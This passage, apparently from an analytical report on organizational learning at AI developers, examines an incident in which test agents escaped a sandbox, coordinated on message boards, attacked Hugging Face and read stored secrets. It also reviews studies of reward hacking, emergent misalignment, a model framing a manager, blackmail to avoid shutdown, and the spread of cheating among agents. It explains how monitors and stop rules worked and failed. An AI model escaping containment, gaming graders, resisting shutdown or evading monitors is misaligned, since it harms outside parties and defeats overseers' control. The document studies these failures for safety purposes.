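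The repair worked as its designers intended. On July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, 47 hours after the new service came online, an agent reached a public website by another route. The earliest runs that outside investigators later examined had started only about three hours before, on the evening of July 7 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Agents had a new message board running later on July 8.

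This was single-loop learning. Responders had new observations (*x*) about a particular flaw, and they changed their actions (*a*) to remove it. They left at least four assumptions in *m* alone:

- **Tests can run without the safeguards on released products.** OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests so that the scores would reflect everything a model could do. The filters stayed off after July 7, and nothing was reading the agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct.
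- **A sandbox is safe once staff have closed the known holes.** A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which an agent runs. OpenAI describes a thorough security assessment of its research systems after the Hugging Face attack, but no such search before the July 7 restart.
- **Agents with separate tasks work separately.** Rebuilding the service erased the first message board, but only as a side effect. Nobody had set out to stop agents from communicating.
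- **A task that no model can solve does no harm.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

The leaders who approved the repair did not understand that agents were cooperating, although the team in May had seen the message board and the responders on June 27 had identified it. This fits Argyris and Schön's remark that an organization can know less than its members. But the leaders did know that software under test had taken control of an internal service and created an account for itself. That alone could have prompted them to ask how the models behaved, as well as how the service had failed. OpenAI restarted the tests because it had fixed a known fault, whereas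 a rule like SUBSAFE's would have kept them off until somebody had evidence that the boundary held.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company had reported the attack to local police before it knew whose models were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

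At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of internal accounts. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

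Also on July 20, OpenAI published the post mentioned earlier about pausing access to another misbehaving internal model, and presented the episode as support for iterative deployment. Its monitoring worked in that case because people were watching how staff used the model. OpenAI had not switched on the same kind of monitoring in the part of the company where the ExploitGym agents ran.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards for the test. It concluded that safety must keep pace with capabilities, a lesson that doesn't identify any decision someone should have made differently. It did not mention the warnings in May and June. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". According to Fortune's *AI executives demand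 OpenAI release more details* (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions at a meeting two days later, saying the company was still investigating.

### What OpenAI changed in August

Most of the dozens of measures in the August 26 report fall into five groups. The table sorts these groups by the four tests that can distinguish the measures. Later paragraphs cover the other two tests, which are whether the old premise is on record and whether the failure prompted the change.

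| Measure | Old practice that it rules out | Reach beyond the July failure | Cost | Position by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Test machines relying on a shared service that can itself reach the internet | All high-risk or untrusted model code | Slower research while staff rebuild systems | A model found another gap on September 20 |
| Wider monitoring | Training and tests with tools but no monitor | Models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level | Computing power for every run | An alert came within 15 minutes on September 20 |
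| 30-minute rule | Leaving a run going while staff work out what an alert means | Any alert in the most severe class | Stopping some runs for false alarms | The September run went on for about two and a half hours after the alert |
| Alignment training | Grading only whether an agent finished the task | Broken tasks, long tasks, instructions from other agents | Hard to separate from work already planned | Under way |
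| Decision rights | Unclear authority to stop a run or approve its restart | All incidents in which a model misbehaves | Slower restarts | OpenAI was still writing the protocol in August |

The changes to **isolation** are partly ordinary repair, but they also drop OpenAI's assumption that it could trust the old sandbox because it had tested it. The new design allows for an attacker who may already control any single machine or service, and puts independent barriers behind each one. A test with one good barrier and an indirect path to the internet through a shared service, which the July rules permitted, would violate the new rules.

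OpenAI **widened its monitoring** of models' chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. Its monitors are programs that read this text and the models' actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around controls. OpenAI had mostly used them on its staff's coding work. It now requires them whenever models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and whenever its more capable Astra models use tools internally.

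OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favorable. During its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch the exact behavior that occurred in July, so a test on July's records is easier than a test on new behavior. The estimate also doesn't account for how people respond to alerts. On June 27, the monitoring worked and responders understood what it had found, but the run continued.

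**The 30-minute rule** deals with that decision. If staff receive an alert of the most severe kind and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop. The new rule reverses that burden of proof, much as SUBSAFE did.

Under the rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a problem appearing, and they then have 30 minutes to decide. If the rule had covered the July 19 alert, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. But the rule depends on the definition of a severe alert, which OpenAI was still developing. Someone who had regarded the June activity as normal for a hacking test might have classed it as less severe.

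**Alignment training** is the least clear case. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behavior that led to the attack. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original and copied it, and the copy earned a high score, so training reinforced the behavior. Attempts like this to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one training run. OpenAI is now adding graders that look at how an agent did a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken or impossible.

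With its new graders of conduct, OpenAI revised the assumption that a high score shows that a model did what people wanted. The revision is limited to what the graders can detect, because a model can also learn to satisfy them. OpenAI wrote that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed and that many of the new methods were in development well before July. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already distinguished finding the underlying problem from patching one instance after another. OpenAI has also kept the goal behind the training. It had trained the main model in the attack to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and it still regards persistence as crucial for complex tasks.

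Decision rights may matter most for the events of June and July, and OpenAI had done least about them by August. It promised to define who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Nearly all the changes in this part of the report were still plans.

### Are internal runs still an exception?

The premise that OpenAI has most plausibly revised is that internal research runs may have weaker safeguards than released products. The incident directly contradicts it, because the models harmed another company even though they had never been publicly released in that form.

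OpenAI's conduct reflected the old premise, as did its July 21 statement, though the company wrote the statement after the attack. The new monitoring rule contradicts that premise. In August it forbade testing a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level with tools and no monitor, which had been allowed in July. Besides hacking tests, the rule covers training on ordinary tasks, such as the spreadsheet work on which agents first went wrong in May, but it exempts weaker models.

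OpenAI kept part of the exception, since it still intends to run hacking tests with its blocking filters off. Its revised premise is that staff may remove safeguards inside the model if the containment and monitoring around it are stronger. This seems reasonable, but it also shows that a revised assumption can be narrower than a company's description of it. In OpenAI's follow-up test, its models tried to compromise outside systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, which suggests that some safeguards could have stayed on.

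The change looks smaller beside OpenAI's earlier written policy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) explains that once OpenAI rates a model "High" for risk, its policy calls for protection against deceptive behavior when the model is used heavily for internal research. Some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented this protection, and had made the same complaint in February. If they are right, OpenAI already recognized the danger of internal use in its espoused theory, and assumed internal use was safe only in its theory-in-use. A new written rule is weak evidence of double-loop learning, because OpenAI already had a similar one.

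The stricter rules may have two causes. OpenAI wrote that it was acting in response to the incident "and, separately," to the capabilities of the coming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown on Astra as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. So OpenAI might have tightened its internal rules in the autumn even without the attack. But the threshold for the monitoring rule is GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable of the two models that took part in the attack, which suggests that the incident shaped this rule more than Astra did.

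OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and wrote that the work had brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Most of this burden counts as repair. The burden of monitoring, which will use computing power and interrupt runs for as long as the rule lasts, is more informative.

### The run that did not stop

The new rules were soon tested. On September 20, while trying to answer a research question, an internal research model found a gap in the network controls of a restricted training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's incident report, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours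 until someone stopped it by hand.

Detection had improved a great deal. In July, agents regained internet access 11 days before anyone at OpenAI noticed, while in September a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two events differ in scale, but the September monitor was watching a training run, which OpenAI might not have monitored under its old practice.

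The failure to stop is harder to interpret. If the alert was in the most severe class, the 30-minute limit passed about two hours before anyone ended the run, and the rule had not yet become part of the staff's theory-in-use. If it was in a lower class, staff may have followed the rule, and the classification needs review. The person who acknowledged the alert may also have assumed that the automatic shutdown would end the run. OpenAI had concluded in August that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, so relying on the shutdown would have repeated the old mistake with a new control.

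Between July 5 and July 7, OpenAI fixed the fault and restarted, assuming that closing the hole was reason enough to do so. In September, it no longer relied on that assumption. It paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only after validating its fixes and completing further simulated attacks. It also decided to stop training the model involved and start a fresh run.

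### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing credits for their analysis, and they valued these credits at about $400,000. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two because OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate.

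Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the July message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most useful conclusion for the question of learning was that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had written in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating.

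These two accounts suggest different lessons. If agents were simply hunting for answers, OpenAI could protect itself mostly by keeping the answers out of reach. If agents with impossible tasks were trying to make cheating look legitimate, the tasks and the scoring also need attention. OpenAI's August documents include the agents' mistaken ideas about the scorer, and its new graders reward agents for reporting broken tasks.

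The investigation had narrow limits, most of which OpenAI set:

- The period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. That left out the message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems up to July 19.
- There were seven questions, about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these.
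- The researchers could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The researchers reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.
- The records were far too long to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. That model had supplied the other 5 percent of the agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

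For organizational learning, the choice of questions matters more than the number of days. None of the seven questions concerns a decision made by a person. The advice of June 27 and the approval to restart on July 7 both fall inside the period, but the researchers had no mandate to ask who gave them or what those people were thinking. They agreed with OpenAI to exclude the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Wijk and colleagues had far more records than the Columbia investigators, but these consisted of what the agents had written rather than managers' slides and emails.

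The results are still valuable for what they cover. An outside group corrected part of the company's first explanation, counted the agents, and published its doubts about its own methods. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigation and thought it important to bring researchers in early.

### Was OpenAI's account shallow?

Critics of OpenAI's report mostly complain that it describes the machines in great detail but hardly describes the people. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that a team had seen agents using a message board several times and had chosen not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone senior. This goes a little further than OpenAI's report, which says that a team "observed" the activity in May without saying what the team decided. But OpenAI could have settled the point with a paragraph on what the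 team thought it was seeing.

OpenAI wrote that its report "focuses on the technical lessons" and that it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests. That review would cover the decisions that best show the company's underlying assumptions. Until OpenAI publishes it, outsiders know that the staff on call on June 27 would now face a stricter rule, but not whether ignorance, confidence in the sandbox or pressure from the release schedule led to the advice. So they cannot tell whether the same influence would weaken the new rule.

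OpenAI was also slow to disclose related events. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that, while dealing with the Hugging Face attack, the company held back a separate case in which a model had turned a wiki page into a message board for agents. In June an agent also got around restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. If OpenAI discovered that event late, while searching old records, the delay shows poor detection more than secrecy. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for disclosing such incidents.

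OpenAI also did a good deal well. It published the June 27 advice, which no outsider had reported, and the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rests on the company's own chronology. A company that only wanted to look reformed could have left the warnings out, so including them counts for more than the apology or the promises. OpenAI also went public a day after connecting its agents with the attack, shut down the model responsible and locked its files away, and delayed research it cared about. Mowshowitz himself gave the company credit for taking the earlier misbehaving model offline.

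The premise that failed was also not careless. Developers test models without filters because they need to know the worst a model could do if someone removed the filters. The agents got out through flaws that nobody, including the service's developer, knew about. The decision to keep the same arrangement after June 27 and July 5 is harder to defend, because by then staff had seen agents find such flaws.

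### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The Times reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their most advanced systems had escaped testing environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's agents hacked three organizations after escaping.

If four developers made similar mistakes within a short time, a shared premise explains them better than the habits of one company's on-call staff. All four need to measure what their models can do, and in each case a test that should have stayed inside the company reached somebody outside it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told the Times that very bad security and sloppy training made this "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, but that the other companies were not much better. OpenAI's systems were also involved in the most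 known incidents of this kind, about a dozen, though a company that searches millions of old records will find more of them than a company that does not.

Anthropic's and Meta's admissions show that their old assumptions about testing failed, but give little evidence of whether the companies replaced those assumptions. To compare the companies, an investigator would need to know the date when staff at each first saw something odd, what they did that day, and how long the tests stayed off before somebody approved a restart. OpenAI has supplied part of this information.

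## Experiments on whether correcting a model's outputs removes the cause

OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery, and later to the Hugging Face attack, partly by changing how it trains its models. Developers often treat a failure as bad behavior that more training can remove, and assume that once a model stops producing the bad output, the cause is gone. A company can seldom check this assumption on its own product, because it changes many things at once. Researchers can test it by training copies of a model that differ only in the correction and comparing them in situations the correction did not cover.

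### From cheating on code to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught models a few ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training them on invented documents or by describing the tricks in each task's instructions. One trick is to make the program exit with a success signal before any test has run. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, choosing tasks that could be beaten with these tricks.

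Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that after models learned to cheat, they also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although nobody had rewarded them for this. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. An earlier experiment produced it by training models to write insecure code, after which they praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

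Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that anybody can download and retrain, using 103 programming problems with loopholes in the grading. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating nearly 100 percent of the time and misbehaved more on unrelated tests. Misbehavior did not increase in the runs where it never learned to cheat. In one of the unrelated tests, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, which gives it a reason to frame one.

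The effect is less regular than this suggests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models cheated consistently, but their misconduct elsewhere was inconsistent. After learning about the reward hacks from documents, one small model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials, and a second run of the same model did so in 39 percent. The rates for a larger model were 15 and 25 percent. Most of the wider misconduct came from that one test. So cheating can spread to other conduct, but how far depends on the model and on details of training that nobody has fully identified.

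### What ordinary safety training left behind

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the misbehaving models standard safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misconduct fell to zero on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. A developer that tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was solved.

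Anthropic had already seen a similar gap in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That training had been enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but not once they began using it as an agent. Continuing to rely on it was an example of what James March called a competence trap.

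The researchers first tried the most direct correction. They wrote about 10,000 scenarios much like the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A third version used conversations quite unlike the test, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test.

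The low score on the test could also mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate on the test was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training directly on the test was likely to "narrowly fix the symptom" and would make the remaining problem harder to detect. They still think direct training is sensible for narrow faults, such as a single known trick for getting around a model's refusals.

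Dubiński and colleagues looked for faults that remained after a correction. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When it was told "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 25 percent when they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

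The experiment closest to a developer's repair gave a weaker result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. This almost eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions. The Python instruction raised the rate about tenfold, but only to 0.4 percent. The extra training removed most of the problem, and the rest would matter mainly to a developer whose product runs millions of coding tasks a day.

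### Changing what the cheating meant

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a remedy that does not involve stopping the cheating. They changed the model's training instructions to describe cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had described it as asking for the unwanted behavior during training so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. For example, a developer can ask outright for code that passes the given tests but fails on everything else.

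Dubiński and colleagues report that the change reduced the wider misconduct in Anthropic's study by 75 to 90 percent. The models kept cheating on the training tasks. Jose and Stastny found much the same in their replication, where models trained under the new instructions cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

Both groups of models earned their rewards by cheating, but only one became much worse in other ways, so the cheating alone cannot have caused the wider misbehavior. A developer would normally see the two together. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate cheating with generally bad character from the human text they are first trained on. If so, rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions also strengthens the rest of that character, while rewarding it for something the instructions allow does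 not.

Ordinary safety training makes a bad behavior less frequent without changing the developer's explanation of the failure. Inoculation prompting requires a different explanation. The developer had assumed in *m* that rewarding an act teaches the model only that act, and now assumes that what the model learns also depends on how the instructions describe the act. This is closer to double-loop learning, since the new assumption applies to every training task, not only those where someone noticed cheating. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

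The revision is only a partial fix, because the developer still trains on tasks that reward cheating and gets a model that cheats on them. Closing the loopholes in those tasks would address the source, but a developer can close only the ones it knows about.

The new assumption may also be incomplete. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation in their open models, and Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation instruction can become a trigger. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same unusual format as that set. When they trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the new model almost never called itself Hitler unless the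 prompt included that instruction. With the instruction, it did so nearly every time, and it often did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

Dubiński and colleagues' experiment is less like real training than Anthropic's. They trained on answers from other sources, whereas in reward training a model learns from its own attempts, usually with written reasoning. When they moved closer to those conditions, the misconduct that the instruction triggered fell by about half in one test and by more than four-fifths in another, but it did not disappear.

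Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could put the new framing into the model itself, so that it would carry over to training that nobody had thought to reframe. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The documents seemed to work, since the model described reward hacking favorably, kept to this view through hostile debate, and rated its own cheating more kindly than before. But when they then trained it on the coding tasks, the runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 scored by cheating runs without the documents.

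The model's answers to questions resembled what Argyris called an espoused theory, and only the later training showed that this theory governed little of its behavior. Jose and Stastny tested one model on one kind of task, and a much larger set of documents might have worked. In a second experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to a previously unrelated ethical view did affect the model's later behavior. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

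### Rejected cheats that spread anyway

A developer can also correct outputs one at a time, by having a reviewer reject bad work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how well this protects a group of AI agents that can see one another's work. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test that every correct solution failed. Its instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not do the task. An honest agent therefore either submitted code that failed the test or reported the fault.

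Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed it from a team's instructions, 4 of 68 did.

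When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped much less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In other experiments, where an automatic check supplied the label, most agents copied cheats marked as rejected. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

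Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may work as permission, which fits the large effect of the label. The record also shows how to pass the faulty test, since honest code always failed it and the cheat was the only example of code that passed. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but the record still shows the method.

The faulty test and the sentence about acceptance are part of *e*, the rule for what counts as an error. The reviewer caught nearly every bad output, but the agents still worked under a rule that failed honest work. Changing the rule late was also less effective than never having had it. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, removing the sentence reduced the number of agents who copied the cheat only from 81 to 68 out of 84. Admitting in the record that the test was faulty cut copying roughly in half for two models, but only from 95 to 81 percent for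 GPT-5.6 Luna.

Other corrections worked better. When the record did not label the cheat, a warning in the team's chat from an honest agent cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. The warning did little if the cheat had already been accepted, and 82 percent still cheated after it. The influence of an accepted cheat also faded when agents started afresh. Among agents who had seen one, 70 percent cheated on a new problem if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 percent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so most of the cause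 lay in the shared record and the grading rule, where a developer could remove it.

The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The setting was artificial, since every problem had a faulty test that honest code could not pass. Real projects have some tests like this, but nobody knows how many.

### Ten failures that training did reduce

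Strong evidence supports the assumption that training can remove a failure when developers can measure that failure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents research how to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and leaking private information. They tested each failure in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The copies read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and saw one another's scores.

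Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On each benchmark, a method's result was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of 0. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

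For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. It usually worked in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the results with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the researchers' methods on all seven. On deception, it closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the researchers' methods, according to Anthropic. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and reported the best.

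When the agents optimized against several benchmarks, these corrections carried over to new tests of the same failure, so they did more than suppress the particular outputs that the agents had trained on. When the agents optimized against only one, the improvement did not carry over. Similarly, the improvement from Anthropic's training on near-copies of its blackmail test did not carry over.

This success is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has defined. Every hidden test in the study measured the same failure as the tests the agents worked on. For example, the extra benchmark for deception also measured deception. Before April 2025, OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy, so an automated researcher told to improve the scores on those tests would have had no reason to reduce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark,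 and they worry most about failures that are rare or too minor in today's models to have one.

OpenAI has some evidence that good conduct can spread from one kind of situation to another, as bad conduct does. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added to a model's training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of training without those conversations. Training on health conversations alone also improved its scores for deception and reward hacking. The model was harder to push into harmful behavior with hostile prompts. Training for general traits may therefore also reduce failures that developers have not listed. But the 53 benchmarks again measure failures that somebody had thought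 of, and nine of them did not improve.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes another, less successful attempt, in which a model was trained on 230,000 fictional accounts of AIs behaving well. The model's scores rose on questions resembling the stories, but on more realistic tests in which it acted as an agent, it did no better than a model trained without them. Researchers cannot yet predict when beneficial training will generalize.

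Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research has no clear test of success, so if AI agents do it, people and AI systems could overlook the same errors and become wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks can measure whether a fix worked. They still caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

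### Two explanations for a falling failure rate

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20 percent of conversations and 20 percent of agent tasks, and that conversations make up 90 percent of its use. Its developer gives it safety training that has the worst effect MacDiarmid and colleagues saw, so misconduct falls to zero in conversations but only to 14 percent in agent tasks. The overall rate is now 1.4 percent (0.1 × 14), a drop of 93 percent. Another developer finds the cause of the same misconduct and removes most of it, so the rate falls to 1.4 percent in both conversations and agent tasks. Both developers would report the same overall drop. If customers then start using the models as agents half the time, the first model's rate rises to 7 percent, while the second's stays at 1.4 percent.

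A large drop is about as likely when the fault is hidden as when it is gone, so the earlier ratio for weighing evidence is close to 1 here. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes the related point that a single overall rate tracks the size of the problem reasonably well but can hide large differences in which behaviors changed. Several experiments have also found that penalizing misconduct can teach a model to conceal it.

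A lower rate of misbehavior can also mean that a model has become better at recognizing tests, as OpenAI notes about its own training on stories. Golechha and colleagues saw a hint of this in one misbehaving model, which behaved better when its instructions mentioned an evaluation than when they included encouragement to act well, though the samples were small.

Some tests can show whether a correction removed a fault or only hid it. Researchers can test the model in settings unlike those used for the correction, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did, or add cues from the original bad training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did. The second method requires knowing which data were bad, and developers investigating an unexpected fault often don't know this. Researchers can also train the model further and see whether the fault returns. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models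 learned to cheat when only 1 percent of the examples in a training set showed cheating, and that the cheating resurfaced during later training by reward. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive later training.

Companies' own records are ambiguous in the same way, and so were the airlines' accident rates. An AI developer may report fewer harmful answers because its leaders revised a premise, or because its staff stopped the kinds of output they had learned to count. In the second case, the fault may remain where nobody is measuring, even if nobody has hidden anything. The six tests therefore check whether a new rule covers cases unlike the failure and lasts when pressure returns.

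But these experiments were done on models, not companies. Researchers can train the same model many times from the same starting point and change one thing, whereas nobody can rerun OpenAI's summer of 2026 with a different rule for restarting tests. Companies also leave evidence that models don't, such as emails, minutes and employees' memories of why they did something. The experiments give a good reason to distrust a falling failure rate by itself, but they cannot show how often a company's failure rate falls while the premise behind the failures stays the same.

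## What insiders say: the dispute over learning by release

Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described their companies' guiding assumptions and why they came to doubt them. Much of the dispute concerns iterative deployment, the practice of learning by releasing systems in steps. Because the dispute is about how a company should learn, OpenAI cannot satisfy its critics by repairing a particular fault.

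### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, contains the company's fullest defense of learning by release. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could only practice for the leap by treating weak systems more cautiously than seemed necessary. OpenAI now expected a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it could learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

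OpenAI argues that real use reveals errors and kinds of misuse that nobody would predict from theory, and that gradual release gives everyone else time to adapt. Suppose a developer builds five models in two years, each better than the last at writing fraudulent emails. If it releases them one at a time, banks and email providers can improve their filters against clumsy frauds before the convincing ones arrive. They would not have that chance if it released only the fifth.

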